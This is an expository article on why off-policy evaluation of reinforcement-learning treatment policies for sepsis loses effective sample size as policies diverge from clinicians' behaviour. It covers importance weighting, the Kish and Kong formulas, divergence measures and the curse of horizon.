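# Effective sample size in offline reinforcement learning for medicine: why policies that depart from clinicians' behaviour are hard to evaluate

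## How can a treatment policy be judged from patients who have already been treated?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions whose consequences may appear only much later. An algorithm searches for a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in every situation, to maximize the total reward over the whole sequence. In games and robotics, the algorithm usually learns by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed set of past records. In medicine, these records come from patients whom clinicians have already treated, and the algorithm uses them to learn a policy for treating future patients.

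A treatment policy learned from patient records usually has to be judged on more records of the same kind. These records show what happened after the clinicians' decisions but reveal much less about cases where the policy would have decided differently. The effective sample size, roughly the number of patients an estimate actually relies on, measures this loss of information. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, calls the field "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence" because most of the literature consists of policies that researchers developed and scored on old data.

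### Sepsis as a sequence of decisions

Sepsis has become the standard test case. It is a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by a faulty response to infection. Clinicians give fluid into a vein to restore blood pressure, and if that is not enough they add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Over 40% of patients who reach that stage, septic shock, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on safety and accountability. It is still unclear how much fluid to give before turning to vasopressors. A randomised trial of 1,000 patients, which Morgenstern (2026) appraised in *ARISE FLUIDS*, compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Practice therefore varies widely, so similar patients have received different treatments, which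 is part of the appeal for offline reinforcement learning.

The usual way of turning sepsis care into a reinforcement learning problem comes from the AI Clinician, a system presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). They used 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an open database of 61,532 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They divided each stay into 4-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. The patient's *state* at a step summarises 48 recorded variables, including blood pressure, laboratory results, age and other illnesses. The *action* is the treatment during the step, one of 25 combinations of five levels of fluid volume and five levels of vasopressor dose. For each treatment, the levels are none and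 four ranges that clinicians used equally often. The *reward* is zero until the record ends, then +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. A *trajectory* is one patient's sequence of states, actions and rewards, and its *horizon* is the number of decisions in it, here at most 18.

A policy gives, for each state, one of the 25 actions or a probability for each of them. The clinicians' policy, called the *behaviour policy*, is how often they chose each treatment for patients in a given state. Researchers must estimate it because it was never written down. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward that patients would obtain under it. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a policy under which a share *m* of patients die has a value of 100(1 − *m*) − 100*m*, or 100 − 200*m*, so 20% mortality corresponds to a value of 60. Many studies also discount later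 rewards, by 1% per step in the AI Clinician, which moves the value somewhat towards zero.

The AI Clinician popularised this set-up, but the approach was not entirely new. Some of the same researchers had already worked on sepsis policies for *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017). Of the thirteen sepsis studies that Sun and Tang (2025) list in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, eleven use 4-hour steps. These design choices can affect the results. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) grouped MIMIC patients into 100 states with a standard clustering algorithm and learned a policy, then repeated the process from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. Fixed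 time steps can also cause problems. In the simulated trial of *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, policies learned from records that researchers had forced into regular intervals adapted poorly to irregular timing, and evaluation on similarly resampled records did not reveal the weakness.

### What the AI Clinician learned, and what its authors claimed

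To choose treatments, the algorithm needs to estimate where each one leads. Komorowski and colleagues grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states by similarity. In a random 80% of the MIMIC patients, they counted how often each action in each state led to each other state, to discharge or to death, and discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They converted the counts to probabilities to get a model of how the disease progresses under treatment, then ran policy iteration on that model. This method starts with a random policy and computes the long-run reward of every action in every state, assuming the patient follows the policy afterwards. It then switches each state to its best action and repeats the process until the policy stops changing. They built 500 such models from different random splits and clusterings, and kept the policy with the highest statistical lower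 bound on its estimated value in the 20% of patients left out of its model.

They then evaluated this policy on a separate American database with 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. Without discounting, a value of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients die, and accounting for discounting would lower that figure further. Actual hospital mortality in the database was 16.4%. The estimate therefore implies that the policy would prevent at least half of the deaths, even though Komorowski and colleagues noted that a decade or more of attempts at new treatments for the disease had failed to reduce mortality.

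On average the policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians did, and patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses came close to the policy's, and rose as doses moved away in either direction. This is weak evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve in MIMIC patients for a policy that never treats anyone and for one that picks treatments at random. The shape arises largely because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective evaluation in clinical trials rather than immediate use, and after other researchers had reviewed the work, they revisited it in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

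### Estimating a value without trying the policy

The direct way to learn a policy's value would be to treat many patients by it and average the outcomes. But a bad policy can kill people, and nobody yet knows whether this one is bad. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey, describes live evaluation in healthcare as rarely feasible for this reason. In *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), policies for the 25-action sepsis problem are still tested only on old records. A randomised trial is eventually needed to compare a finished policy with usual care, but it cannot sort through 500 candidates, and those who approve trials will want some reason to expect benefit beforehand.

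Off-policy evaluation estimates the average reward that patients like those in the records would have obtained if the learned policy, rather than their clinicians, had chosen the treatments. Some estimators multiply each patient's recorded outcome by an *importance weight*, the probability of that patient's treatments under the learned policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. Others fit a model of how patients respond to treatment and use it to predict the outcome of following the learned policy. According to Zhao, reweighting is correct on average under strong support, but its estimates can vary enormously from sample to sample, while modelling gives steadier estimates that are wrong where the model is wrong. Some estimators combine the two methods.

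### Support and unmeasured confounding

Either way the answer holds only under conditions that the choice of estimator does nothing to secure.

*Support*, which epidemiologists call positivity, requires that clinicians sometimes gave patients in the same state every treatment that the learned policy would give them. Formally, if the learned policy has π(*a* | *s*) > 0 for a treatment *a* in a state *s*, the behaviour policy must also give that treatment a probability above zero. For example, a learned policy might give large volumes of fluid to septic patients with heart failure or end-stage kidney disease, which clinicians avoid because these patients tolerate extra fluid badly. Morgenstern notes that these illnesses were also among the main reasons why eligible patients did not enter the ARISE FLUIDS trial. Neither past practice nor that trial therefore offers much evidence on what the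 fluid would do to them.

A probability just above zero satisfies the definition but is of little practical use. The AI Clinician's 13,666 training patients contributed at most 18 decisions each, or about 246,000 decisions over 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and treatment. That is an average of about 13 per combination, but the decisions are not spread evenly. According to *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians avoid vasopressors about 85% of the time, so the 20 actions that include one account for about 15% of decisions. At that rate, the AI Clinician's data would hold an average of two or three decisions for each combination of a state with a vasopressor dose. This scarcity explains the rule about discarding rare transitions and the concern about a policy that uses vasopressors nearly twice as often as clinicians did.

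*Confounding* arises when something influences both the treatment and the outcome. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of severely ill septic patients, who may receive fluid earlier than healthier ones and still do worse. A naive comparison would then make early fluid look harmful. If the state includes severity, an estimator can compare patients of similar severity. The condition of *no unmeasured confounding* requires that the state contain everything that affected both the clinicians' choice and the patient's outcome. No statistical test can establish this, so researchers have to ask clinicians what they base their decisions on and whether it is recorded in the chart.

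Medical records do not always show why a clinician chose a treatment. Clinicians stop vasopressors when a patient recovers, but also when they and the family agree to replace life-sustaining treatment with comfort care. Ren and Liao (2026) point out in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* that the records do not label the goal of care. They trained a model on MIMIC-III to imitate clinicians' doses, then raised the lactate readings in the test records (high lactate is a sign of shock) and left everything else unchanged. The intensity of treatment fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, where guidelines recommend more. Yet the model's estimated value was slightly higher than that of a rival whose doses rose with lactate, 65.3 against 63.4, so this usual measure did not reveal the problem. Ren and Liao attribute the fall to patients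 in comfort care, which is a reasonable inference but cannot be confirmed without the missing label.

Komorowski and colleagues anticipated this problem and used a proxy to exclude patients: those who received vasopressors, stopped receiving them at the end of data collection, and died within 24 hours of that point. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more general method, which is to assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors can act and compute the range of policy values compatible with that limit. A narrow range makes the estimate somewhat more credible, while a wide one means that a doctor's unrecorded impressions could explain the apparent benefit.

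Many researchers do not mention these conditions. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies, 31 of which used reinforcement learning. Support went unmentioned in 54 of the 79 studies, and the need to measure all confounders in 25. Such omissions were more common in the reinforcement learning studies than in the rest.

### When no severely ill patient went untreated

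Suppose that clinicians aggressively treat all 200 patients in the most severe state, and half of them die. If survival earns a reward of +100 and death earns −100, the average reward for aggressive treatment in that state is 0. No average can be calculated for withholding treatment, because every patient was treated. An algorithm that chooses the action with the highest estimated reward may still have an estimate for it, because a model that generalises across states will fill the gap, perhaps from mildly ill patients who went untreated and of whom 95% survived. Their average reward is +90, which is higher than 0, so the learned policy withholds treatment from the patients who need it most. Data from 200,000 such patients would not help if all of them were treated, because there would still be no evidence of what happens without treatment.

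When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to the MIMIC sepsis patients, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for those with the most severe organ failure. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated treatments that clinicians had rarely or never tried above treatments with known poor results.

Off-policy evaluation does not reliably reveal the mistake. Gottesman and colleagues also used a weighted estimator without an outcome model to score a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors. This policy appeared to outperform every other policy they compared, including the clinicians'. Only patients who had received neither treatment at any step could contribute to that score, and those patients were at lower risk from the start.

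## How does the effective sample size count the patients who inform an estimate?

Treated patients contributed nothing to the never-treat policy's score because their importance weights were zero. The effective sample size depends only on these weights.

### The weight of one patient

Write *b*(*a* | *s*) for the behaviour policy's counterpart of π(*a* | *s*). The probability of a whole trajectory is then a long product, which Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, write out. It starts with the chance that a patient arrives in the first recorded state. Each step then adds two factors: the chance that the policy picks the recorded treatment, and the chance that a patient who gets that treatment in that state moves to the next recorded state. Under the behaviour policy the product is the same, with *b* in place of π. Dividing one product by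 the other cancels the starting state and every movement between states, and leaves only the treatment choices:

*w* = ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / *b*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

The symbol ∏ₜ means that the ratios for all steps *t* are multiplied together. The result contains no model of the disease, which is a large part of the method's appeal in sepsis, where nobody has a reliable model.

Suppose a patient has three recorded decisions, which the learned policy would have made with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 and clinicians make with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The ratios are 2, 1 and 3, which multiply to give a weight of 6, so this patient's outcome counts six times. If the learned policy is deterministic, it assigns a single treatment to each state, so every numerator is 1 or 0 and one disagreement at any step makes the weight zero. A patient whose treatments match the policy at every step gets a weight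 of 1 divided by the product of the clinicians' probabilities. The heaviest weights therefore go to patients whose clinicians made unusual choices that match the policy.

### Averaging the weighted outcomes

*Ordinary importance sampling* multiplies each patient's total reward *R* by the weight *w* and averages over all *n* patients, giving (1/*n*) Σ *wR*. The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the data collection equals the policy's true value. This is because each trajectory appears in the records with its probability under the behaviour policy, and the weight, which is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, converts that into its probability under the learned policy. Unbiasedness requires support and the correct *b*.

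The same argument shows that correct weights average 1, which gives researchers a simple check on estimated weights. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of clot-preventing drugs after stroke, evaluated a policy on 44,894 patients and reported a largest weight of 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Even if every other patient had a weight of zero, the average would be about 22 billion. Correct weights would almost never have an average that high, so the estimated probabilities of some clinicians' decisions must have been far too small.

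An estimator that is right on average over many repeated datasets can still be far off on a single one. Suppose that two patients out of ten have weights of 30, the rest have weights of zero, and both of those two survived. If survival scores +100, the estimate is 600, although the highest possible value is 100. Gottesman and colleagues found much larger errors over 50 random splits of their sepsis records, where the estimators that do not divide by the sum of the weights gave values that were unrealistic by many orders of magnitude.

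*Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights, giving Σ *wR* / Σ *w*. The result is a weighted average of observed outcomes, so it stays between −100 and +100. The two survivors above now give an estimate of 100, which is a possible value but still a poor guide. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) explains that WIS is more stable because a very large weight enters the denominator as well as the numerator, which damps its effect.

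Normalising the weights biases the estimate. With a single patient the weight cancels, and the estimate is that patient's outcome under the clinicians' care, whatever the learned policy would have done. The bias disappears as the number of patients, *n*, grows, so the estimator is *consistent*. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, note that bias and variance both typically shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. The squared bias therefore shrinks faster than the variance and is negligible beside it in large samples, though not necessarily in small ones.

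Accepting some small-sample bias from weighted importance sampling (WIS) in return for lower variance is usually worthwhile. Precup and colleagues tested both estimators on 100 randomly generated decision problems. The policy of interest chose the first of two actions 80% of the time, and the data came from a policy that chose it 50% or 20% of the time. With up to 1,000 recorded sequences, ordinary importance sampling converged slowly and was highly variable, and WIS did much better. Outside medicine the two estimators are often called IPS and SNIPS, as in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026), which describes the same reduction in variance in return for small-sample bias.

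*Per-decision* importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later treatments cannot affect it. The estimate stays unbiased because the later ratios average 1, and dropping them removes some of the noise. This helps in a problem such as diabetes, where there can be a reward at every step for keeping blood glucose in range. In the usual sepsis problem, the only reward comes at the end, so it is multiplied by all the ratios and the per-decision estimate is identical to the ordinary one.

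Precup and colleagues also give a weighted per-decision version, which they describe as biased but consistent. However, their printed formula divides by the sum of the weights over all steps and all patients. If each of 18 steps gave a reward of 1, without discounting, the formula would return 1 when the true value is 18. This may be why the version did surprisingly poorly in their simulations. Dividing the weighted rewards at each step by the sum of the weights at that step, then adding up the steps, avoids the problem and keeps the lower variance.

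All of these estimators depend on how well researchers have estimated *b*. If clinicians choose a treatment 2% of the time and the fitted model estimates 1%, the weight of every patient who received it doubles. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) proved that estimating *b* from the patient's whole history, rather than just the current state, lowers the variance of ordinary importance sampling in large samples but raises its bias in small ones.

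### From weights to a number of patients

A WIS estimate from 4,000 patients with very unequal weights is less precise than a plain average of 4,000 outcomes. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of patients a plain average would need to be equally precise.

The quickest derivation, which Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures, gives, treats the weights as fixed numbers and the outcomes as independent, all with the same variance σ². The variance of the weighted average is then σ² Σ *w*² / (Σ *w*)². A plain average of *m* patients has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

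ESS = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the effective sample size. It ranges from 1, when a single patient holds all the weight, to *n*, when all the weights are equal.

An equivalent form shows what drives it. Divide the top and bottom by *n*², and the formula becomes *n* times the squared mean of the weights over their mean square. The mean square is the squared mean plus the variance, so

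ESS = *n* / (1 + CV²)

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, the effective sample size is half the actual sample size.

Owen qualifies the assumption that the weights are fixed, and for patients the objection to it is serious, because a patient's treatments determine the weight and also influence the outcome, and how ill the patient was affects both. In 1992 the statistician Augustine Kong justified the same formula with random weights, using a definition of effective sample size that suits medicine better. It is the number of patients, treated under the learned policy itself, whose plain average outcome would vary as much as the WIS estimate does. Kong left out some of the steps, and Elvira and colleagues filled them in. Here is the argument in condensed form, where *V* is the policy's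 true value.

The definition is ESS = *n* × (variance of a plain average of *n* patients treated under the learned policy) / (variance of the WIS estimate). It compares only variances, so it ignores the bias of WIS and gives too high an ESS where that bias is large. It also assumes that the patients are independent and that one behaviour policy produced all the records, although a hospital database covers many clinicians over many years.

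The variance of WIS has no simple exact expression because the estimate is a ratio of two random sums. A Taylor expansion, which approximates the ratio near its average with a simpler function, gives a variance of about (1/*n*) × the mean of *w*²(*R* − *V*)² among patients treated by clinicians. One factor of *w* converts this mean into a mean over patients treated under the learned policy, so the variance is also about (1/*n*) × the mean of *w*(*R* − *V*)² among those patients.

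The strongest approximation replaces the mean of this product with the mean weight times the variance of the outcome. The outcome's variance then cancels from the definition, leaving ESS ≈ *n* / (mean of *w*² under the behaviour policy). Estimating the mean of *w*² from the observed weights and dividing it by the square of their mean gives Kish's formula again.

The replacement is exact only if, under the learned policy, a patient's weight is unrelated to how far the outcome lies from the average. Suppose survival is scored 100 and death −100, and 20% of patients die under the policy, so its value is 60. A survivor's reward is 40 away from that value and a death's is 160 away, so at equal weight each death adds 16 times as much to the variance as each survivor. If deaths tend to carry heavy weights, the true effective sample size is smaller than the formula gives, and if survivors do, it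 is larger. Kong and two colleagues conceded in 1994 that the missing term is not guaranteed to be small, but they liked that the formula does not depend on the outcome, so one number serves for every outcome. Elvira and colleagues doubt that the formula is even a reasonable approximation after so many assumptions. Dutta, Liu and Tang, in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, regard it as a practical approximation for WIS and not a general measure of uncertainty.

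Taken at face value, the ESS can be converted into a standard error in mortality. With 20% mortality and rewards of ±100, the standard deviation of one patient's reward is 80, so the standard error of the estimated value is about 80 divided by the square root of the ESS. An ESS of 25 gives a standard error of 16, which is 8 percentage points of mortality. A standard error of 1 percentage point requires an ESS of 1,600. A treatment that lowered sepsis mortality by 2 percentage points would be a major advance, but an evaluation with an ESS of 25 could not detect it.

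### Ten patients, two policies

Suppose clinicians give treatments A and B equally often, and a learned policy always gives A. Of ten patients, five received A and have a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and five received B and have a weight of 0. The weights sum to 10 and their squares to 20, so the ESS is 100/20 = 5. This matches the number of patients who inform the estimate, which is the average outcome of the five who received A.

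Now suppose that clinicians give A to 90% of patients and B to 10%, while the learned policy gives A with probability 0.09 and B with probability 0.91. Of ten patients, the nine who received A each have a weight of 0.09/0.9 = 0.1, and the one who received B has a weight of 0.91/0.1 = 9.1. The weights again sum to 10, but their squares sum to 82.9, so the ESS is 100/82.9, or about 1.2. The patient who received B has 91% of the total weight. If that patient survived and the other nine died, the estimated value would be 91 − 9 = 82, which corresponds to a mortality of 9%. If that patient died and the other nine survived, the estimated mortality would be 91%.

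A large sample can still have a small ESS. Owen describes a simulation of a ten-task software project that should take 15 days, used to estimate the chance that it takes more than 70. To produce more of these rare delays, the simulation drew every task's duration from a distribution with four times the usual mean, then reweighted the results. The ESS of 10,000 simulated projects was about 4.9, and one project held 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date, and drawing 200,000 new projects, raised the ESS to about 7,470. Researchers working with old patient records cannot draw new data in this way, because the clinicians chose the treatments years ago.

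### The distance between the policies

The low ESS in the second example is partly due to chance, since there are only ten patients, but it mostly depends on the two policies. As the number of patients grows, ESS/*n* approaches 1 divided by the mean squared weight. *Importance Sampling* (2015) and *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) both give this limit. Here the mean squared weight is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 9.1² = 8.29, so about 12% of a large sample remains effective, and ten thousand patients would be worth roughly 1,200.

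The mean squared weight is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Writing *p*(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ under the learned policy and *q*(τ) for its probability under the behaviour policy, it is

Σ *q*(τ) × (*p*(τ)/*q*(τ))² = Σ *p*(τ)² / *q*(τ)

with the sum running over all possible trajectories. Its logarithm is the *second-order Rényi divergence*, *D*₂, and the mean squared weight minus 1 is the *chi-square divergence*, χ². Hence

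ESS/*n* → exp(−*D*₂) = 1 / (1 + χ²)

Both divergences are zero when the two policies choose each treatment with the same probability for every patient, and the effective sample size then equals the full sample size. Each further decision multiplies a patient's weight by another probability ratio, so the divergences can grow with the number of decisions.

The distance is not symmetric. If clinicians choose A and B equally often and the learned policy gives A 99% of the time, the mean squared weight is 1.96 and about half the sample survives. If clinicians instead give A 99% of the time and the learned policy splits evenly, the mean squared weight is about 25, which leaves 4%. Varied practice can therefore be used to evaluate a policy that nearly always chooses one treatment without losing most of the sample, but uniform practice leaves a small effective sample for almost any other policy.

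The divergence also gives error bounds that do not depend on Kong's approximations. Metelli and colleagues prove that the variance of ordinary importance sampling is at most the squared largest reward divided by *n*/exp(*D*₂). *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) shows that the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimator, WIS, is at most four times the squared largest reward divided by the same quantity. On the ±100 scale, an effective sample of 100 therefore means a typical error of at most 20, or 10 percentage points of mortality. The approximate formula estimates the error at 8, or 4 percentage points. Calculating the bound requires the true divergence, which nobody knows for real clinicians. The true *n*/exp(*D*₂) can also fall below 1, although the formula applied to observed weights always gives at least 1.

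*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, a sample size of about the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence is both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. This divergence is the average logarithm of the weight under the learned policy. For the second ten-patient example, the required size is about 6, compared with a mean squared weight of 8.29. The exponential of the divergence never exceeds the mean squared weight, so the ESS is somewhat pessimistic by this standard.

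Keeping a new policy close to the existing one can raise the ESS. Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, studied a Microsoft support bot that made one decision at a time. They report that penalising new policies for departing from the one that had collected the data could raise the ESS fivefold. This narrowed the confidence intervals by a factor of √5, about 2.2, with no substantial effect on the average reward.

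### Two quantities with the same name

Medical papers use "effective sample size" for two different numbers. Gottesman and colleagues define it as the number of patients whose importance weight is not zero. For their learned sepsis policy, this was an average of 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* instead uses the formula and reports 93.6 out of 44,894. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2021), which also studies sepsis policies, cites both Gottesman and colleagues and a textbook by Owen for a single effective sample size, as if the two definitions were the same.

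The formula never exceeds the count and equals it only when all the non-zero weights are the same, but the gap can be very large. For a deterministic policy and a single decision, the count as a share of *n* is, on average, the mean probability that clinicians choose the recommended treatment. The formula gives approximately the harmonic mean of that probability, which small values dominate. Karampatziakis and colleagues give an example with 20 possible actions. The existing system takes its preferred action about 90% of the time and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all 20, so each non-preferred action has a probability of 0.005. A new policy agrees with the preferred action in half of all cases and chooses some other action in the rest. About 45% of the records match the new policy, but the ESS by the formula is only about 1% of the sample, because matches are very rare in the half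 where the policies disagree and each has a weight of 200.

The count of patients with non-zero weights can also rise sharply when a change in the policy adds almost no information. Suppose 10 of 100 patients received B and the rest received A, clinicians give B 10% of the time, and the learned policy always gives B. The count and the effective sample size are both 10. If the policy instead gives B with probability 0.99 and A with probability 0.01, every patient has a non-zero weight, so the count rises to 100, but the effective sample size rises only to 10.2.

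Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that are not deterministic, because more patients then have non-zero weights. The advice is sound if the policy spreads its probability over treatments that clinicians commonly give, but giving each of those treatments a tiny probability increases only the number of patients with non-zero weights. Their figure of 25 counts the patients whose treatment matched a deterministic policy. Those patients have unequal weights, so the formula for effective sample size would give less than 25.

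## Why does the effective sample shrink as a policy moves away from clinicians?

Suppose a learned policy recommends a single treatment at each decision, and clinicians choose that treatment with probability *p* every time. Only patients whose clinicians matched the policy at all *H* decisions keep any weight. They make up a share *p*ᴴ of the sample and each has a weight of 1/*p*ᴴ, so the mean squared weight is also 1/*p*ᴴ. In a large sample this gives

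ESS ≈ *n* × *p*ᴴ

The sepsis test set that Gottesman and colleagues used had 3,855 patients, and the average stay in their data was 13 four-hour steps. If every stay lasted exactly 13 steps, 90% agreement with clinicians at each step would leave an ESS of about 980. Agreement of 70% would leave 37, and agreement of 50% would leave fewer than one. At 50%, about 62% of datasets of this size would contain no matching patient, so the WIS estimate would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

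The average agreement over a stay is a poor predictor of the ESS, because the probabilities multiply. If clinicians agree with the policy 85% of the time at ten decisions and 20% of the time at the other three, the average is still 70%, but the ESS is 6, compared with 37 if agreement were 70% at every decision. A few unusual decisions, such as starting a vasopressor early, can therefore make a policy very hard to evaluate even if it matches ordinary practice otherwise.

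### The curse of horizon

Keeping half of the sample over 13 decisions requires about 95% agreement at each decision. Over 72 decisions, one per hour for three days, it requires 99%. Jiang and Xie (2025) call this the "curse of horizon" in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a review of the theory. They assume that no treatment is more than *C* times as likely under the learned policy as under the behaviour policy. The weights then cannot exceed *C*ᴴ, and the error of ordinary importance sampling is at most roughly the largest possible total reward times √(*C*ᴴ/*n*). For the deterministic policy above, *C* is 1/*p*, so *n*/*C*ᴴ is again *n* × *p*ᴴ. The bound stays manageable if *C* exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/*H*. With 13 decisions, this limits the loss to a factor of about 2.6, but only policies very close to what clinicians already do meet the condition.

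WIS still has this problem, even though it divides by the sum of the weights. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that in some problems WIS needs a number of trajectories proportional to 2ᴴ to cut its mean squared error by a constant factor. These are worst cases, but the ESS formula gives the same growth for any policy that clinicians match half the time.

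The curse of horizon comes from weighting whole sequences. Jiang and Xie give the example of a single state with two actions, where the behaviour policy picks between them at random. Each action makes up about half of the recorded decisions, so a moderate dataset should be enough to evaluate a policy that always picks the first. But importance sampling uses only the sequences in which every action was the first one, which are 1 in 2ᴴ when each sequence has H decisions. Some estimators avoid the product of ratios by weighting states instead of sequences, and in an example in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) those weights stay constant however long the sequence is.

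### Policies that sometimes do what clinicians do

A stochastic policy gives each treatment some probability, so a single disagreement lowers a patient's weight without making it zero. If a policy follows the recommendation with probability λ at each decision and otherwise draws a treatment from the clinicians' own pattern, the ratio for a step is λ/*p* + 1 − λ when the clinicians gave the recommended treatment and 1 − λ when they gave another. The mean squared ratio per decision is 1 + λ²(1/*p* − 1), so the ESS is *n*/[1 + λ²(1/*p* − 1)]<sup>*H*</sup>.

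Because λ enters as a square, moderate mixing has a large effect. For 3,855 patients with 13 decisions each, the formula gives:

| Clinicians' agreement with the recommendation | Policy always follows it | Follows it 90% of the time | Follows it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 980 | 1,257 | 2,700 |
| 70% | 37 | 80 | 1,027 |
| 50% | under 1 | 2 | 212 |

The estimate then applies to the mixture. With only one decision, a policy that follows a better recommendation half the time delivers half of that recommendation's benefit, so the effect to detect also shrinks.

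Even a policy built to imitate clinicians can lose nearly the whole sample. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a small neural network to predict clinicians' doses in MIMIC-III, without using outcome data. When they scored it as a policy on 500 held-out patients with about 10 decisions each, the ESS was 2.46. They attribute this to small departures at each step that compound over the stay. Some of those departures are artificial, because the clinicians' probabilities came from a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start. The weights therefore partly measure the difference between two estimates of the same behaviour. Pei and colleagues also sharpened the first network's probabilities, which moves them towards the treatments it already favours. A policy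 that always took the treatment with the highest estimated value had an ESS of 1.09, so its score depended almost entirely on one patient.

For a second cohort of 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, Pei and colleagues reduced the problem to five vasopressor levels and mixed every policy with an estimate of the clinicians' policy. They gave the learned policies the largest share of the mixture that kept the ESS on validation patients at 10% or more at every time step, with no patient holding more than about a tenth of the weight. The imitation network's ESS stayed at 97 or more in all three groups of roughly 190 patients. But a policy of picking doses at random, mixed in the same way, had an estimated value of 0.330, the same as the clinicians'. Random vasopressor doses would presumably harm patients in intensive care, so the mixtures probably contained too little of the original policies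 for the evaluation to tell good ones from bad.

### Dose levels, late outcomes and unequal stays

Splitting treatments into finer categories lowers agreement. Suppose clinicians match a policy's vasopressor level 90% of the time and, independently, its fluid level 80% of the time. They then match both 72% of the time. Over 13 steps, 3,855 patients would give an ESS of about 980 for a policy that controls only vasopressors, 212 for one that controls only fluid and 54 for one that controls both. Jiang and Xie note that if researchers could choose the behaviour policy without knowing which policy they would later evaluate, they would do best to pick every treatment equally often. *C* would then equal the number of treatments, 25 in the usual sepsis problem. Clinicians do not pick every treatment equally often, so the ratio is far larger for doses they rarely use.

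The stroke study *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* shows how much rare treatments can reduce the ESS even with few decisions. Each patient had only two decisions, with six possible treatments, but 58.9% of patients received the most common treatment and 1.7% the rarest. The ESS was 93.6 out of 44,894, which implies a mean squared weight of about 480. At 70% agreement per decision, it would take about 17 decisions to reduce the ESS that much. Part of the loss must come from the badly estimated probabilities behind the study's largest weights, but the imbalance between treatments alone could cause a loss this large. If the rarest treatment had the same 1.7% share at both decisions, and the decisions were independent, a policy that always recommended it would match about 13 patients.

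Learning algorithms usually make deterministic recommendations. When two neighbouring doses are almost equally good, the algorithm gives one of them all the probability, and every patient who received the other gets no weight in the evaluation. Clinicians may have had no strong preference, so the evaluation can lose much of its sample over differences that hardly matter medically.

The effective sample shrinks more when outcomes come late, because per-decision weighting helps only with rewards that arrive early. With 3,855 patients and 70% agreement at each decision, the ESS is about 2,700 for a reward after the first decision, 650 after five and 37 after 13. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that per-decision weighting does not always have lower variance than weighting the whole trajectory.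 The variance of the total also depends on how the terms for the different rewards vary together.

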